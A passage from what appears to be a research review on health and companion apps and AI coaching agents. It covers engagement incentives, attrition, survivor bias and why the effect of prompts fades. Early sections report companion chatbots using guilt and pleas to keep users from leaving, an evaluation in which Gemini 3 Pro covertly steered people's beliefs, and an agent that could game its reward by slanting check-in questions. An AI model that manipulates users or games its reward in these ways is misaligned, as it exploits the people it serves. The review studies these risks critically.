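Sax (2021), in *Optimization of What?*, argues that commercial health apps always have a reason to optimize engagement. Whether providers earn money from purchases, advertising, subscriptions or user data, they earn more if more people stay active. They can experiment continually to learn what keeps people in the app. A focus on health makes this easier, because almost everyone wants to be healthy and an app can present almost anything, from headphones to alarm clocks, as part of wellness.

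Personalization makes the problem worse because an agent can use the same knowledge to help or exploit a user. If an agent learns that John feels guilty on Sunday evenings, it could suggest a gentle plan for Monday, or it could offer him a paid programme when he is most likely to give in. Sax defines manipulation as deliberately and covertly influencing someone's decisions to serve one's own ends, by targeting traits one can exploit. The manipulator may still consider the person's interests, but only when doing so serves those ends.

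This definition requires intent, so an algorithm that drifted into harmful influence by accident would not count as manipulation, though Carroll and colleagues would still count it as influence. A company that noticed the drift and kept the algorithm because it made money would be harder to excuse.

The evidence that companies behave this way is indirect. Sax relies partly on 2018 job advertisements from the meditation app company Headspace for people to increase growth, engagement and retention. Sax acknowledges that these suggest how the company operated but do not prove it. A company that wants to retain users may also want to help them.

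Apps may also change how much people value health. *Commercial mHealth Apps and Unjust Value Trade-offs* discusses "healthism", the tendency to judge more and more of life by its effect on health. Someone who started using an app to help them run three times a week could come to see every meal and evening out as a health decision, and then rate the app more highly for advising on all of them.

More direct evidence comes from companion apps, which offer friendship, romance or emotional support. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers used a language model to hold short conversations, ended each one with a farewell and collected 200 replies per app. Two of the researchers then judged whether each reply used emotional manipulation, such as saying that the user was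 leaving too soon or that the chatbot needed them.

| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The average was 37.4% across the five apps other than Flourish. Flourish is a wellness app from a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. Its result shows that a companion app can let people leave, but one app is not enough evidence to attribute that result to its purpose or business model. It is also unclear from the audit whether designers wrote the pleas into the other apps or the models learned them.

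In a follow-up experiment, 1,161 US adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. After a neutral farewell, they stayed for another 16 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages on average. When the chatbot replied that it had one more thing to say before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent an average of 3.6 messages. Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages, but enjoyment did not. In about 75% of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, people said again that they wanted to leave.

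De Freitas and colleagues also found that these replies made people more likely to say they would stop using the app. A provider that cared about subscriptions in April might therefore avoid such replies, just as a longer planning horizon can discourage clickbait. This incentive protects users only against tactics that eventually drive them away, so it would not protect Alice, who is happy with the assistant that soothed her.

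### What could keep adaptation in check

Designers could allow an agent to persuade people rationally but not to manipulate them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes rational persuasion, which offers relevant facts and sound reasons, from manipulation, which bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason. Under this rule, the agent could explain to John why rest helps a sore knee, but it could not exaggerate the danger or make him feel guilty.

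Enforcing the rule would not necessarily prevent unwanted changes. Nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India tested whether Google's Gemini 3 Pro could steer participants on public policy, finance or health while hiding its goal. The model changed both beliefs and behaviour. The frequency of its manipulative tactics did not consistently predict its success, so a model that used few of them could still have a large effect. Akbulut and colleagues point out that manipulation is wrong even when it fails.

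A stricter limit would restrict which actions the agent can take. HeartSteps V2 can only send a walking suggestion or stay silent, so it has far fewer ways to change what John values than a language-model coach, which can say almost anything.

Another safeguard is to accept a change only if the user endorses it on reflection. Endorsement after the change is weak evidence, because the agent's influence may have produced the endorsement too, as it may have for Alice. It is stronger evidence if the user gives it in advance. At setup, John could say he wants the agent to help him enjoy running but not to talk him out of exercise. On a day when she has energy, Diana could ask for nudges and limit how many she will accept when tired.

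Advance permission works for changes the agent might cause, but nobody can list every injury, new job or new interest that might change their goals. For those changes, the agent has to accept what the user says later. The Dynamic Reward MDP does not let users directly rate changes to their own values, and Carroll and colleagues suggest adding this option. They doubt that designers could find out what a person would want if fully informed and free of bias, since nobody reaches that state.

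The remaining option is to base the reward on something other than use or approval. HeartSteps V2 counts steps and Oralytics measures brushing, and an agent cannot raise either number by flattering someone or keeping them in the app. This removes much of the danger of training on hearts or continued conversation. An agent could still pressure the user, because guilt might get John to walk. A fixed measure can also go out of date, as the step count did when he took up swimming.

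The reward therefore has to change when John's goals do, but the agent should not gain from the answer he gives. If easy weeks earn it 9 and running earns it 6, a learning algorithm that controls the monthly check-in can get more reward by wording the question in favour of rest. Designers could set the wording themselves and exclude the answers from the agent's training, so that an answer changes the goal without rewarding the behaviour that led to it. They could also include activities in the check-in that the agent has never promoted, since its earlier messages may already have affected what John thinks of asking for.

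## What it means when people stop using an agent

John could delete his running app in April because he now runs out of habit, because he has disliked its messages since the first day, or because he has taken up swimming, which the app does not support. Only the switch to swimming would count as erosion, but the company would see an inactive account in all three cases.

### Two kinds of attrition

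*The Law of Attrition* (Eysenbach, 2005) states that in any trial of an online health programme, a substantial share of people stop using the programme or leave the trial. The first is called non-usage attrition. The second is called dropout attrition, and it includes people who don't return the final questionnaire. Eysenbach expected the two to go together, because people who lose interest in a programme also lose interest in questions about it. But people can fill in every questionnaire without ever using the programme, or use it keenly and ignore the questionnaires.

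Whether people stop using a programme depends on more than the software. Among casual visitors to MoodGYM, an online programme for depression, 97 of 19,607 (0.5%) completed all five modules, compared with 41 of 182 people (22.5%) in a trial where research assistants contacted the participants. Both groups used the same programme, so much of the difference must have come from who signed up and whether anyone followed up with them.

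Money can also keep people in a study. *Digital therapeutics for mental health* (Nwosu, Boardman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which people with substance use disorder came to a clinic twice a week and earned an average of $277 in prizes over 12 weeks. Only 12% dropped out. The programme's advantage over the control condition disappeared when the prizes ended.

### What the shape of the curve suggests

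An attrition curve shows the share of people who remain at each point in time. Eysenbach describes three shapes and suggests a cause for each.

| Curve | What happens | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | The same proportion of the remaining users leaves in each period | Steady loss, much like a chance event |
| Sigmoid | Most people stay at first, then many leave, then a stable group remains | Curiosity keeps people for a while, until the programme disappoints them |
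| L-shaped | Many people leave at once, then a stable group remains | Many of those who signed up were the wrong users |

The logarithmic curve gets its name because it becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. If a proportion q of the remaining users leaves each week, the share left after t weeks is:

P(t) = (1 − q)ᵗ

If 10% of the remaining users stop each week (q = 10%), about 25% are left after 13 weeks. Eysenbach recommends reporting the usage half-life, the time until half of users have stopped, which is about 6.6 weeks here. If two programmes each lose users at a constant weekly rate, researchers can compare them with a single number, ln P_A(t) ÷ ln P_B(t), where P(t) is the share of users remaining at time t. This ratio is the same at every date. If programme A loses 10% a week and programme B loses 20%, it is 0.47.

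The shape of a dropout curve is weak evidence about why people stay or leave. Suppose 70% of an agent's users each have a 50% chance of leaving in any week, and the other 30% have a 2% chance. The share of remaining users who leave each week falls from 36% in week 1 to about 2% in week 10 because nearly all the users likely to leave have already gone, not because anyone has become more attached to the agent. If many users leave in week 8, they may be disappointed, or they may have finished an eight-week exercise plan and no longer need the agent.

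### How many people stay

*Real-World Meditation App Engagement* (Adams, Davies and colleagues, 2026) has the newest detailed figures, from 668 new users of Medito, a free meditation app, over 30 days. *Engagement With a Behavior Change App for Alcohol Reduction* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2020) analyses data from 19,233 users of Drink Less, an app that helps heavy drinkers in the UK cut down. *When and Why Adults Abandon Lifestyle Behavior and Mental Health Mobile Apps* (Kidman, Curtis and colleagues, 2024) reviews 18 studies covering 525,824 people. Nwosu and colleagues also cite retention figures for 93 Android apps for mental wellbeing.

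| Source | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Adams and colleagues | Share of people who used Medito on a given day | 27.7% on day 7, 18.9% on day 14, 16.3% on day 30 |
| Nwosu and colleagues | Median retention across 93 apps | 3.9% at 15 days, 3.3% at 30 days |
| Bell and colleagues | Time until half of users had begun a gap of at least seven days | 22 days |
| Kidman and colleagues | Median share of users who had abandoned an app by day 100 | About 70% |

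These measures are not interchangeable. Someone who meditates twice a week is missing from Medito's figures on most days. Adams and colleagues report a period of use for 455 people, half of whom used the app again about 12 days or more after first opening it. That half is about a third of the whole sample, compared with the 18.9% who used the app on day 14. In the Drink Less data, someone who took a week off and then returned still counted as disengaged. Kidman and colleagues found that other studies required two or even four weeks without use to count someone as disengaged.

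Averages also hide large differences between users. Bell and colleagues sorted Drink Less users into three groups by their app use over the first 30 days. The "fast disengagers" (57% of users) had a 1% chance of opening the app on day 30, the "slow disengagers" (19%) had a 10% chance, and the "engagers" (24%) had a 69% chance. These figures imply an average of about 19% across all users.

Most people who stop do so within days or weeks, usually too soon for their goals to have changed. The typical Medito user planned 300 minutes of meditation in the first month and did 16. People who planned more did only slightly more (correlation 0.09). When people leave early, the cause is probably weak intentions or a poor match at setup. Erosion is a more plausible explanation when someone leaves after weeks of regular use, but retention figures seldom show those people separately.

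*Rates of Attrition and Dropout in App-Based Interventions for Chronic Disease* (Meyerowitz-Katz, Ravi and colleagues, 2020) pooled 17 studies and found an average dropout rate of 43%, with 40% in randomized trials and 49% in observational studies. Some of the studies counted people who left the study as dropouts, while others counted people who stopped using the app. The trial with the lowest rate, 9% over a year, counted anyone who had sent a single report through the app as still taking part. Nwosu and colleagues report a pooled dropout rate of 26.2% across 18 trials of apps for depression. That rate rose to 47.8% after they adjusted for studies that were probably never published.

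Differences between the groups in a trial are more informative, because people are assigned to the groups at random. *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials* reviewed mental-health programmes for workers. In trials of online programmes, dropout averaged 31.7% in the groups offered the programme and 24.5% in the control groups. Being offered the programme seems to have led more people to leave, probably because it took extra effort, although some may have left because they already felt better.

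### Leaving because the agent has worked

Christensen and Mackinnon (2006), in *The Law of Attrition Revisited*, object to treating every departure as a failure. They point out that many young people do not recognize "lousy feelings" as depression or anxiety. A short visit to a website can give them a name for the problem, and one module may be all they wanted. Christensen and Mackinnon suggest that dropouts "may well be e-attainers", people who got what they came for. They add that attrition is also high outside software, with a third of patients commonly dropping out of psychiatric drug trials.

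Early data from MoodGYM are ambiguous. People who had committed to all five modules were more likely to continue, but almost nobody in any group went beyond the third. Three modules may have been enough for them, or they may have been unwilling to do more.

Eysenbach (2006), replying to *The Law of Attrition Revisited* under the same title, agreed with many of its points but rejected the suggestion that studying attrition means dwelling on the negative. If a trial finds no benefit and has no usage data, researchers cannot tell whether the programme failed or people never used it.

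Later studies asked people why they had stopped. *Digital Health Applications for Mental Disorders in Germany Among Users and Nonusers* surveyed people who had used approved health apps that German doctors can prescribe. Those who had not finished the programme, or were unsure whether they had, rated possible reasons for stopping and could agree with more than one.

| Reason for stopping | Share who agreed |
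|---|---|
| They could not personalize the app enough | 45% |
| They noticed no benefit | 39% |
| They got bored | 33% |
| The app did not fit their daily routine | 31% |
| They had already achieved the effect they wanted | 18% |
| The app had technical problems | 6% |

By this measure, people who left dissatisfied outnumbered those who left satisfied by about two to one. The complaint about personalization is the most relevant to alignment, but the survey does not show whether the app had suited these people at first.

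A smaller share of people left satisfied in *Exploring dropout in internet-delivered cognitive behavioral therapy for insomnia*, where 8–10% of participants said they had stopped because they had improved enough. *Beyond Abandonment to Next Steps* (Epstein, Caraway and colleagues, 2016) surveyed 193 people who had once tracked their exercise, spending or location. About 12% of the former exercise trackers and 14% of the former spending trackers had stopped because they had learned enough. Nearly all of these people still used what they had learned, and one compared the software to training wheels that it was time to take off.

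Epstein and colleagues also found that some people stopped because their lives had changed, including 13% of those who tracked exercise. One participant "gave up running and started to do other types of exercise", almost exactly as John did. The most common reason among people who tracked exercise, given by 46%, was the effort of collecting the data. Some of them felt guilty about stopping, so people may blame themselves when a tool does not suit them.

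In these studies, between 8% and 18% of people who stopped gave success as a reason. Not every departure is therefore a failure, but success doesn't explain most attrition. These figures may overstate success, because someone who deleted an app after ten minutes is less likely to fill in a survey about it, and people may prefer to say that they succeeded than that they gave up. *Barriers to and Facilitators for Using Nutrition Apps* lists reaching a goal and abandoning it as separate reasons for leaving, although the person stops recording meals in both cases.

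Health outcomes are better evidence than remembered reasons, but the findings are mixed. *Continuous Improvement of Chronic Tinnitus Through a 9-Month Smartphone-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports no significant difference in improvement over the first three months between people who dropped out and those who completed the programme. Some dropouts may have left satisfied and others disappointed, but few gave a reason. Nwosu and colleagues describe a trial of an online insomnia programme in which people who completed fewer than four of the six modules did no better than the control group. Those people may have differed from the start, but the result gives little support to the idea that early leavers had usually got what they needed.

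### More use without a clear benefit

People may keep using an agent that does little for them, just as some may stop using one because it has helped them. The best evidence on this comes from studies that increased use and measured what else changed.

*How Notifications Affect Engagement With a Behavior Change App* (Bell, Garnett and colleagues, 2023) reports a micro-randomized trial with 350 new Drink Less users. At eight o'clock each evening for 30 days, the app sent a notification with probability 0.6. People opened the app within the hour on about 13% of evenings with a notification and 3.6% of evenings without one. After adjustment for other differences, a notification made people 3.5 times as likely to open the app.

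People opened the app within 24 hours after 35% of the draws that led to a notification and 28% of those that did not. This difference of about 7 percentage points was smaller than the difference of about 9 points in the first hour, so roughly a quarter of the extra openings in that hour seem to have been visits that people would have made later in the day anyway.

Bell and colleagues also assigned 98 people to receive no notifications and 121 to receive a standard reminder every day at 11 a.m. The median time to disengagement was 7 days without notifications and 11 days in both the daily-reminder group and the micro-randomized trial. By day 23, 73% of people without notifications had disengaged, compared with 69% of those with the daily reminder and 66% of those in the micro-randomized trial. These differences were not statistically significant, but the team had planned for 400 people in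 each of the two smaller groups, so the study could easily have missed a modest delay in disengagement. People's drinking diaries were also too incomplete to show whether anyone drank less.

In *Bloom*, Jörke, Chung and colleagues (2026) measured exercise as well as app use. They gave 54 people an app with weekly exercise plans, notifications and a lock-screen picture of a garden that grew as they completed their plans. For 26 of them, the app also included Beebo, a language-model coach that discussed their goals and helped them change their plans. Over four weeks, the group with Beebo spent 5.6 times as long in the app as the other group.

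Both groups became more active. The share of people who did at least 150 minutes of physical activity a week rose from 31% to 74% with Beebo and from 41% to 71% without it. The increase in daily steps was an estimated 692 smaller with Beebo than without it, but the standard error was 432, so the data fit anything from a small advantage for Beebo to a much larger one for the simpler app. Every group had an app and the researchers paid participants, so some of the increase in both groups may have come from taking part in a study.

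Time in the app was a poor guide even to how much support people received. People without Beebo spent 126 seconds in the app on the first day and about 12 on the last, but they could still see the garden and the notifications without opening it. In interviews, people in both groups mostly credited their plans, the garden and the notifications, rather than the chat, with keeping them on track.

Beebo may have helped in ways that step counts don't measure. On a five-point scale, participants' belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points among those with the coach and 0.8 among those without it. Jörke and colleagues think such changes could lead to more exercise later, but a four-week study could not test this. A coach that people enjoy talking to can still ask too little of them. Some participants wanted Beebo to push them harder, and one said it "kind of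 was talking me out of doing the work".

### Survivor bias

Attrition also distorts what a company or researcher can learn from the people who remain. Suppose an agent helps 30% of its users by 0.5 on some scale and the other 70% by 0.1. At first, the average gain is:

0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22

If the 70% leave, the average among current users rises to 0.5. The agent seems to have become more than twice as helpful, although nobody's gain has changed. This is survivor bias, an error that comes from looking only at those who remain. It can hide erosion or create the appearance of it, depending on who leaves:

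| What happens | Average gain at first | Average among remaining users |
|---|---|---|
| The 70% with small gains leave, and nobody's gain changes | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| The same people leave, and the gain of those who stay falls from 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| The 30% with large gains leave because they have reached their goals | 0.22 | 0.10 |

In the middle case, the average has gone up even though the agent has become much less useful to everyone who still has it. The average has fallen by more than half in the last case, although the agent succeeded with the people who left. The same bias can affect responses to prompts, because the average may hold steady if the people who tire of the prompts fastest leave.

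People who keep using real apps differ from those who leave. Among Drink Less users, 28% of those who kept using the app were at risk of alcohol dependence when they joined, compared with 34% of those who stopped using it quickly. In the Medito study, people with more psychological distress tended to use the app less, although the correlation was weak (−0.14). A company that improved its agent using data from current users would have less data on some of the people who most needed help.

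Researchers usually correct for this by averaging over everyone who started, including those who stopped using the agent. In the example, that gives 0.22 if the people who stopped keep their small gains. But this method requires knowing their outcomes, so study dropout can damage the evidence more than non-use does. If the 70% who stopped also leave the study, and their average gain could be anything from 0 to 0.5, the average for everyone could be anything from 0.15 to 0.5.

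Eysenbach points out that an average over everyone also understates what a programme does for those who keep using it. For programmes with many early leavers and a stable group of users, he suggests a "run-in and withdrawal" trial. Everyone starts with the programme, and once the early leavers have gone, the researchers withdraw it from some of the remaining users at random. If John were still using his running app in April, a trial like this could show whether people like him were still running more than they would without it.

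## Whether the same prompts lose their effect over months

A micro-randomized trial can show whether John's reminder still makes him run more often in week ten than he would without it. The main trials of walking prompts found the strongest effects in the first few weeks. Later effects are less clear because few trials lasted longer than six weeks.

### Six weeks of walking suggestions

*Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity* (2019) reports the original results of the first HeartSteps trial, which had 44 adults. Averaged over the six weeks, a suggestion added 35 steps to the average of about 253 that people took in the next half hour. This 14% increase was just short of statistical significance (p = .06). At the start of the trial, a suggestion added 167 steps, or 66% (p < .01).

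The effect came from walking suggestions, which added 59 steps on average (24%, p = .02) and 271 at the start (107%, p < .01). Suggestions to get up and move briefly had no detectable effect.

These figures allow a rough estimate of when the effect disappeared. If it fell in a straight line, its average over 42 days equals its value on day 21. The effect of a walking suggestion would then have fallen by 212 steps in three weeks, or about 10 a day, and reached zero around day 27. By day 42 it would have been about −150 steps, meaning that suggestions reduced walking. More plausibly, the effect dropped quickly and then levelled off near zero, since a straight line fitted to such a curve would also end below zero.

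In *Daily Motivational Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in University Students*, Figueroa, Deliu and colleagues (2022) found a similar decline over the same length of time. They randomly varied the daily texts that 93 students received and measured how their step counts changed from one day to the next. At first, a text led to 729 extra steps (p = .012), but the effect shrank as the trial went on. Motivational messages seemed to account for the early gain (717 steps, p = .083), while feedback on the student's own steps did not help (−276 steps, p = .4), though neither figure was statistically significant.

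### Six months of texts after heart problems

The best evidence beyond six weeks comes from VALENTINE, a trial with 108 patients starting cardiac rehabilitation, a supervised exercise programme for people with heart disease. Four times a day, software chose at random whether to send each patient a text encouraging light activity, and a smartwatch counted the patient's steps over the next hour. *Text Messages to Promote Physical Activity in Patients with Cardiovascular Disease* (Golbus, Shi and colleagues, 2024) reports 70,552 of these randomizations over six months. Because Apple Watches and Fitbits measure activity differently, the team planned from the start to analyse their data separately.

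| Days in the trial | Effect of a text, Apple Watch (68 people) | Effect of a text, Fitbit (40 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–30 | +10% (95% CI −1 to 20) | +17% (95% CI 7 to 28) |
| 31–120 | +1% (95% CI −4 to 5) | No effect |
| 121–182 | +6% (95% CI 0 to 11) | No effect |

The Fitbit results show an early benefit that disappeared. The Apple Watch results can't show that users' response changed. The effect seems to vanish after a month and return two months before the end, but a constant effect of 4% would lie within all three intervals.

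If the late recovery was real, patients may have been responding to different texts. The texts depended partly on how long a patient had been in rehabilitation, with new phases on days 31 and 121 (Atluri, Gupta and colleagues, 2026, *Characteristics of Tailored Text Messages Associated With Increased Physical Activity*). Patients may also have had less help from elsewhere as rehabilitation ended, so a text could make more difference. The gap between the two devices is also hard to interpret, because patients got the watch that worked with the phone they already owned, and the two groups may have differed in other ways.

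Comparing VALENTINE with HeartSteps suggests that the number of prompts alone doesn't determine how fast their effect fades. VALENTINE patients had a 25% chance of a text at each decision point and got about 0.9 texts a day, or 27 in the first month. HeartSteps participants could have received about 80 suggestions by day 27. If only the number of prompts mattered, the effect should have lasted about three times as long in VALENTINE as in HeartSteps, but the response among VALENTINE's Fitbit users had gone by the second period. The trials differed in their participants and messages, so this comparison is only suggestive. Exact repetition probably wasn't the cause, since the VALENTINE software chose from 284 different texts.

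### A year of HeartSteps

*Advancing Behavioral Intervention and Theory Development for Mobile Health* (Spruijt-Metz, Marlin and colleagues, 2022) describes HeartSteps II, which is separate from the 90-day trial of HeartSteps V2. The researchers planned to follow between 60 and 96 inactive, overweight adults for a year. As in HeartSteps V2, a learning algorithm randomizes walking suggestions five times a day. The app also randomizes morning messages and, whenever the wristband has counted fewer than 150 steps in 40 minutes, suggestions to get up.

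Once a week, the app asks people what got in the way of being active and whether they expect the same obstacle next week. It then proposes a goal 20 minutes above what they managed in the past week, up to 150 minutes, which they can raise or lower. A record of these answers and goals could help explain a weaker response to the prompts, because it shows when someone's circumstances or ambitions changed.

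*A dynamic Bayesian network approach to modeling engagement and walking behavior* (De La Torre, El Mistiri and colleagues, 2025) analysed the data from ten participants, modelling each separately. All ten looked at more pages of the app on days when they received more messages, with an estimated 13 to 26 extra page views per message.

This does not show that prompts kept working all year, because the model assumes that a message has the same effect on any day and so could not detect a weakening effect. The ten people also had unusually complete data. Page views measure engagement rather than walking. For four of the five Hispanic or Latino participants, days with more page views also had more steps, but people may open an activity app more when they have been active.

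### Whether a personalized AI nudge wears off

A prompt might keep its effect longer if it showed people a fitter version of themselves. In *Does Personalized Nudging Wear Off?*, He, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested this with AI self-modeling, which uses AI to create a recording of someone as they would like to be. They put each participant's face on a video of a fitter person doing wall-sits and crunches. Participants watched a video before each exercise, then exercised until they could do no more.

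In a one-week study with 28 people, the videos improved performance on crunches but not reliably on wall-sits. Encouragement in an AI copy of the person's own voice did not help, and many participants thought it sounded funny or distracting. The team then compared the videos with ordinary instructions over four weeks with 31 people, 18 of whom were in the first study.

By the final week, the video group had improved on its first-day performance by 31 percentage points more than the control group in wall-sits (standard error 13) and 28 points more in crunches (standard error 8). The video group kept its advantage throughout, but the increase from first-week leads of about 18 and 15 points was not statistically significant. It gained most of its lead early, then its improvement slowed after about two weeks. In the last week, both groups improved at about the same rate.

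Unlike performance, enjoyment peaked between days 5 and 7 in the video group and then fell towards the control group's level. Each person had only two videos per exercise, and one participant who lost interest blamed "the high repetitiveness of the videos". Confidence in being able to exercise mostly kept rising.

He and colleagues conclude that people got used to the videos but adopted the ideal shown in them as their own standard. That is possible, but people who train harder for two weeks also get stronger, and daily exercise would preserve that gain whatever they thought of the videos. The study cannot show what a video in week four added, because everyone in the video group was supposed to watch every day. Only 15 of the 31 participants were still active at the end.

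### Effects that appeared late or stayed flat

Prompts that teach a skill might work better with practice. In *Proximal Effects of a Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation*, Vinci, Sutton and colleagues (2025) tested short mindfulness exercises and motivational messages over two weeks with people quitting smoking. In the second and final week, participants rated their negative mood at 1.98 on a five-point scale after a prompt and 2.07 without one (p = .01). In the four days before they quit, they had rated it slightly higher after a prompt than without one. Vinci and colleagues suggest that people needed time to learn the exercises.

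The evidence for this is weak. The analysis covers only 16 of the 38 participants, those who wore the sensors and completed most of the exercises. It compares nine outcomes in three periods, and this was the only significant result of the 27. If the tests were independent and the prompts did nothing, there would be about a one in three chance of at least one such result. The sensors also failed to detect nearly all the moments when people were stressed or smoking, so the study provides little evidence about how the exercises work when people need them most.

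A longer trial found no weakening over time, but its prompts had no effect to begin with. *HabitWalk* (Baretta, Gillmann and colleagues, 2024) asked inactive adults in Switzerland to take a brisk 15-minute walk after a daily cue of their choice, such as lunch. On each of 105 days, the app had a 50% chance of sending a reminder and a separate 50% chance of setting a short morning task to strengthen the person's commitment. The team had expected the effects on habit strength to weaken over time.

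But a reminder had no detectable benefit on average. It changed habit strength by −0.05 points on a five-point scale (95% CI −0.11 to 0.00) and the day's steps by 26 (95% CI −466 to 518). The team had aimed for 34 participants but could analyse only 24 of the 40 who started, because the other 16 had too many missing answers. Over the same months, the odds that someone recorded a walk fell by about 1% a day, although the effect of reminders had not changed.

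Small trials are even worse at detecting a change in an effect than at detecting the effect itself. Suppose a prompt adds 60 steps in the first half of a trial and 20 in the second, for an average of 40. If the standard error of that average is 20, the average is just large enough to be significant. Each half has half the data, so the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 40. The difference is also 40 steps, or about one standard error, so a trial of this size would usually find no significant change even though the prompt had lost two thirds of its effect.

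A change in people's behaviour or mood can also look like a change in the effect of the prompts. In *Personalizing digital mental health*, the average mood of 373 adults rose for about two weeks and then levelled off. None of the six kinds of message improved mood by more than 0.06 points on a nine-point scale, compared with days without one, so the levelling off does not show that the messages stopped helping. In the wider trial, depression and anxiety fell by about a quarter, with no significant difference between people who did and did not receive the tips.

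The response also may not rise or fall steadily. In *A Theory-Informed, Personalized mHealth Intervention for Adolescents*, a pilot study, heart rates half an hour after a prompt were clearly above baseline only in the second of three weeks. This analysis had fewer than 20 participants and compared their heart rates with their own baseline rather than with random moments without a prompt, so other changes in their lives could explain the result.

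### Rival explanations of a weaker response

A prompt could lose its effect for at least six reasons. These have different implications for what people do without a prompt and what would restore the response.

| Explanation | Behaviour without a prompt | What should restore the response |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation: people respond less because the prompt has become familiar | Stays the same | A break, or longer gaps between prompts |
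| Burden: the prompts have become annoying | Stays the same or falls, and people may mute the agent | Fewer prompts, or prompts that ask less |
| Lost novelty: the agent was exciting because it was new | Falls from an early peak | New features or content |
| Habit already formed | Rises | Nothing, unless the habit breaks |
| Changed goals | Falls for the old activity and may rise for another | Support for the new goal |
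| Seasonal change | Follows the time of year | The return of the earlier season |

*Physical activity improves early with text messages in patients with heart problems*, from the University of Michigan, describes the decline in the VALENTINE trial as natural, because patients get used to the messages. The trial did not test that against other explanations.

Gotzian (2020), in *Modeling the decreasing intervention effect in digital health*, a master's thesis, expresses habituation as a simple model from learning theory:

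Nₜ = a Sₜ₋₁ + b Nₜ₋₁

Impact of a prompt at time t = 1 − Nₜ

S is 1 if the agent sent a prompt and 0 if it did not. N is a resistance that grows with each prompt and fades between them, at rates set by a and b. With a = 0.1, b = 0.9 and one decision point a day, N reaches 0.65 after ten daily prompts, so the next prompt has 35% of its original impact. After 20 daily prompts, the impact is down to 12%. If the agent then stays silent for ten days, N falls to 0.31 and the impact recovers to 69%. If the agent instead sent a prompt every other day from the start, the impact would settle at about 53%, whereas with daily prompts it would keep falling toward zero.

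Gotzian's full model adds a second process, in which walking encourages more walking whether or not a prompt came first. This was meant to explain why people's total daily steps in the HeartSteps data did not fall when their response to suggestions did. At the start, two to three suggestions a day at 167 steps each would have added roughly 330 to 500 steps to the daily total. When that effect faded, the total should have fallen by the same amount unless people walked more at other times.

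Their daily total may have stayed steady because they were forming a habit, as Gotzian proposes. Or the early suggestions may only have moved walks that people would have taken later in the day, leaving no gain in the total to lose. A fall of a few hundred steps could also have been too small to detect among 37 people whose activity varied from day to day.

### Which explanations the data can separate

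The trials provide the most evidence about season. VALENTINE enrolled patients over 17 months, so their first months fell at different times of year, and winter weather cannot easily explain why Fitbit users responded most in their first month. HabitWalk ran only from May to October, so most participants went from summer into autumn during the trial. Adding the month did not improve the team's model of daily steps, but this is weak evidence against a seasonal effect because the trial had so few people and they all started at around the same time.

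Habit formation probably does not explain why prompts lose their effect within a month. In HabitWalk, 17 of the 24 participants still had habit scores below the midpoint of the scale after 15 weeks, and the habit studies described earlier suggest that exercise habits usually take months to form. However, some people may become more active before the behaviour is automatic, which would also reduce how much a prompt can add.

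Habituation and burden are harder to tell apart, partly because the burden of too many demands can eventually lead to habituation, as De La Torre and colleagues describe. Analysts can test for either because chance variation in a trial's schedule gives some people several prompts in a row and others very few. They can then check whether the next prompt has less effect after a run of them. If it does, recent prompts are part of the problem, but step counts alone can't show whether people had stopped noticing the prompts or had become irritated by them.

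Muting would be a better sign of irritation, but the main result can leave it out. HeartSteps excluded the hours when people had switched suggestions off, so the average response could hold steady while burden grew. Researchers therefore need to report how often people mute the agent as well as how they respond when it is on. In Drink Less, people who received no notifications did not stay longer than those who did, so burden does not seem to have driven people away.

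A pause in the messages would test whether the response recovers with rest. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* is a protocol for a trial in patients with vulnerable plaques in their heart arteries. It schedules two periods of randomized messages, in months 4 to 6 and months 10 to 12 of a larger study, with a pause between them. If the effect faded during the first period and returned at the start of the second, that would suggest habituation rather than a lasting change of goal. The result would not be conclusive, because the messages might also seem new again and the season would be different.

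Changed goals are the explanation that matters most for alignment, and step counts reveal little about them. On randomly chosen mornings, HabitWalk asked people how important the walk was to them, but the team used the question to strengthen commitment, not to measure it. In a future trial, answers to the same question could show whether people who stopped responding to reminders still wanted to take the walk.

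### What a weaker response says about alignment

The effect of a prompt can shrink for good or bad reasons, as an invented example with John shows.

| | Chance of a run without a reminder | Chance of a run with a reminder | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 20% | 50% | 30 points |
| April, John runs out of habit | 75% | 77% | 2 points |
| April, John has stopped noticing the reminder | 20% | 22% | 2 points |
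| April, John has taken up swimming | 3% | 5% | 2 points |

The prompts have the same effect in all three versions of April. In the first, the agent has succeeded and could send fewer reminders. In the second, it has the right goal, but John needs a different kind of help. The third is the only one in which the agent is pursuing a goal that John has given up. The second can also count as erosion if John still wants help that works, but the remedy is to change the prompt, not the goal.

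The VALENTINE trial is an example of why the fading effect of a prompt is a poor measure of the whole programme. *A randomized trial of a mobile health intervention to augment cardiac rehabilitation* compares patients who received the app and texts with patients who received only a smartwatch. After six months, the two groups did not differ overall in how far they could walk in six minutes. Among Fitbit users, though, those with the app and texts had improved by a clinically meaningful distance, even though their response to individual texts had disappeared after the first month. The researchers had not planned this comparison and advise caution, so the result may be due to chance. It could also reflect the rest of the app, or lasting benefits from early activity.

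A strong response doesn't prove alignment either. If John runs only when the agent makes him feel guilty, the effect could stay at 30 points for months. The schoolchildren who learned to wait for study reminders would also have shown a benefit on reminder days.

The agent can identify the first version of April from its own records, because in that version John runs on most days without a reminder. To tell the other two apart, it would have to detect the swimming or ask him.

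## Whether adaptive agents hold up better than fixed ones

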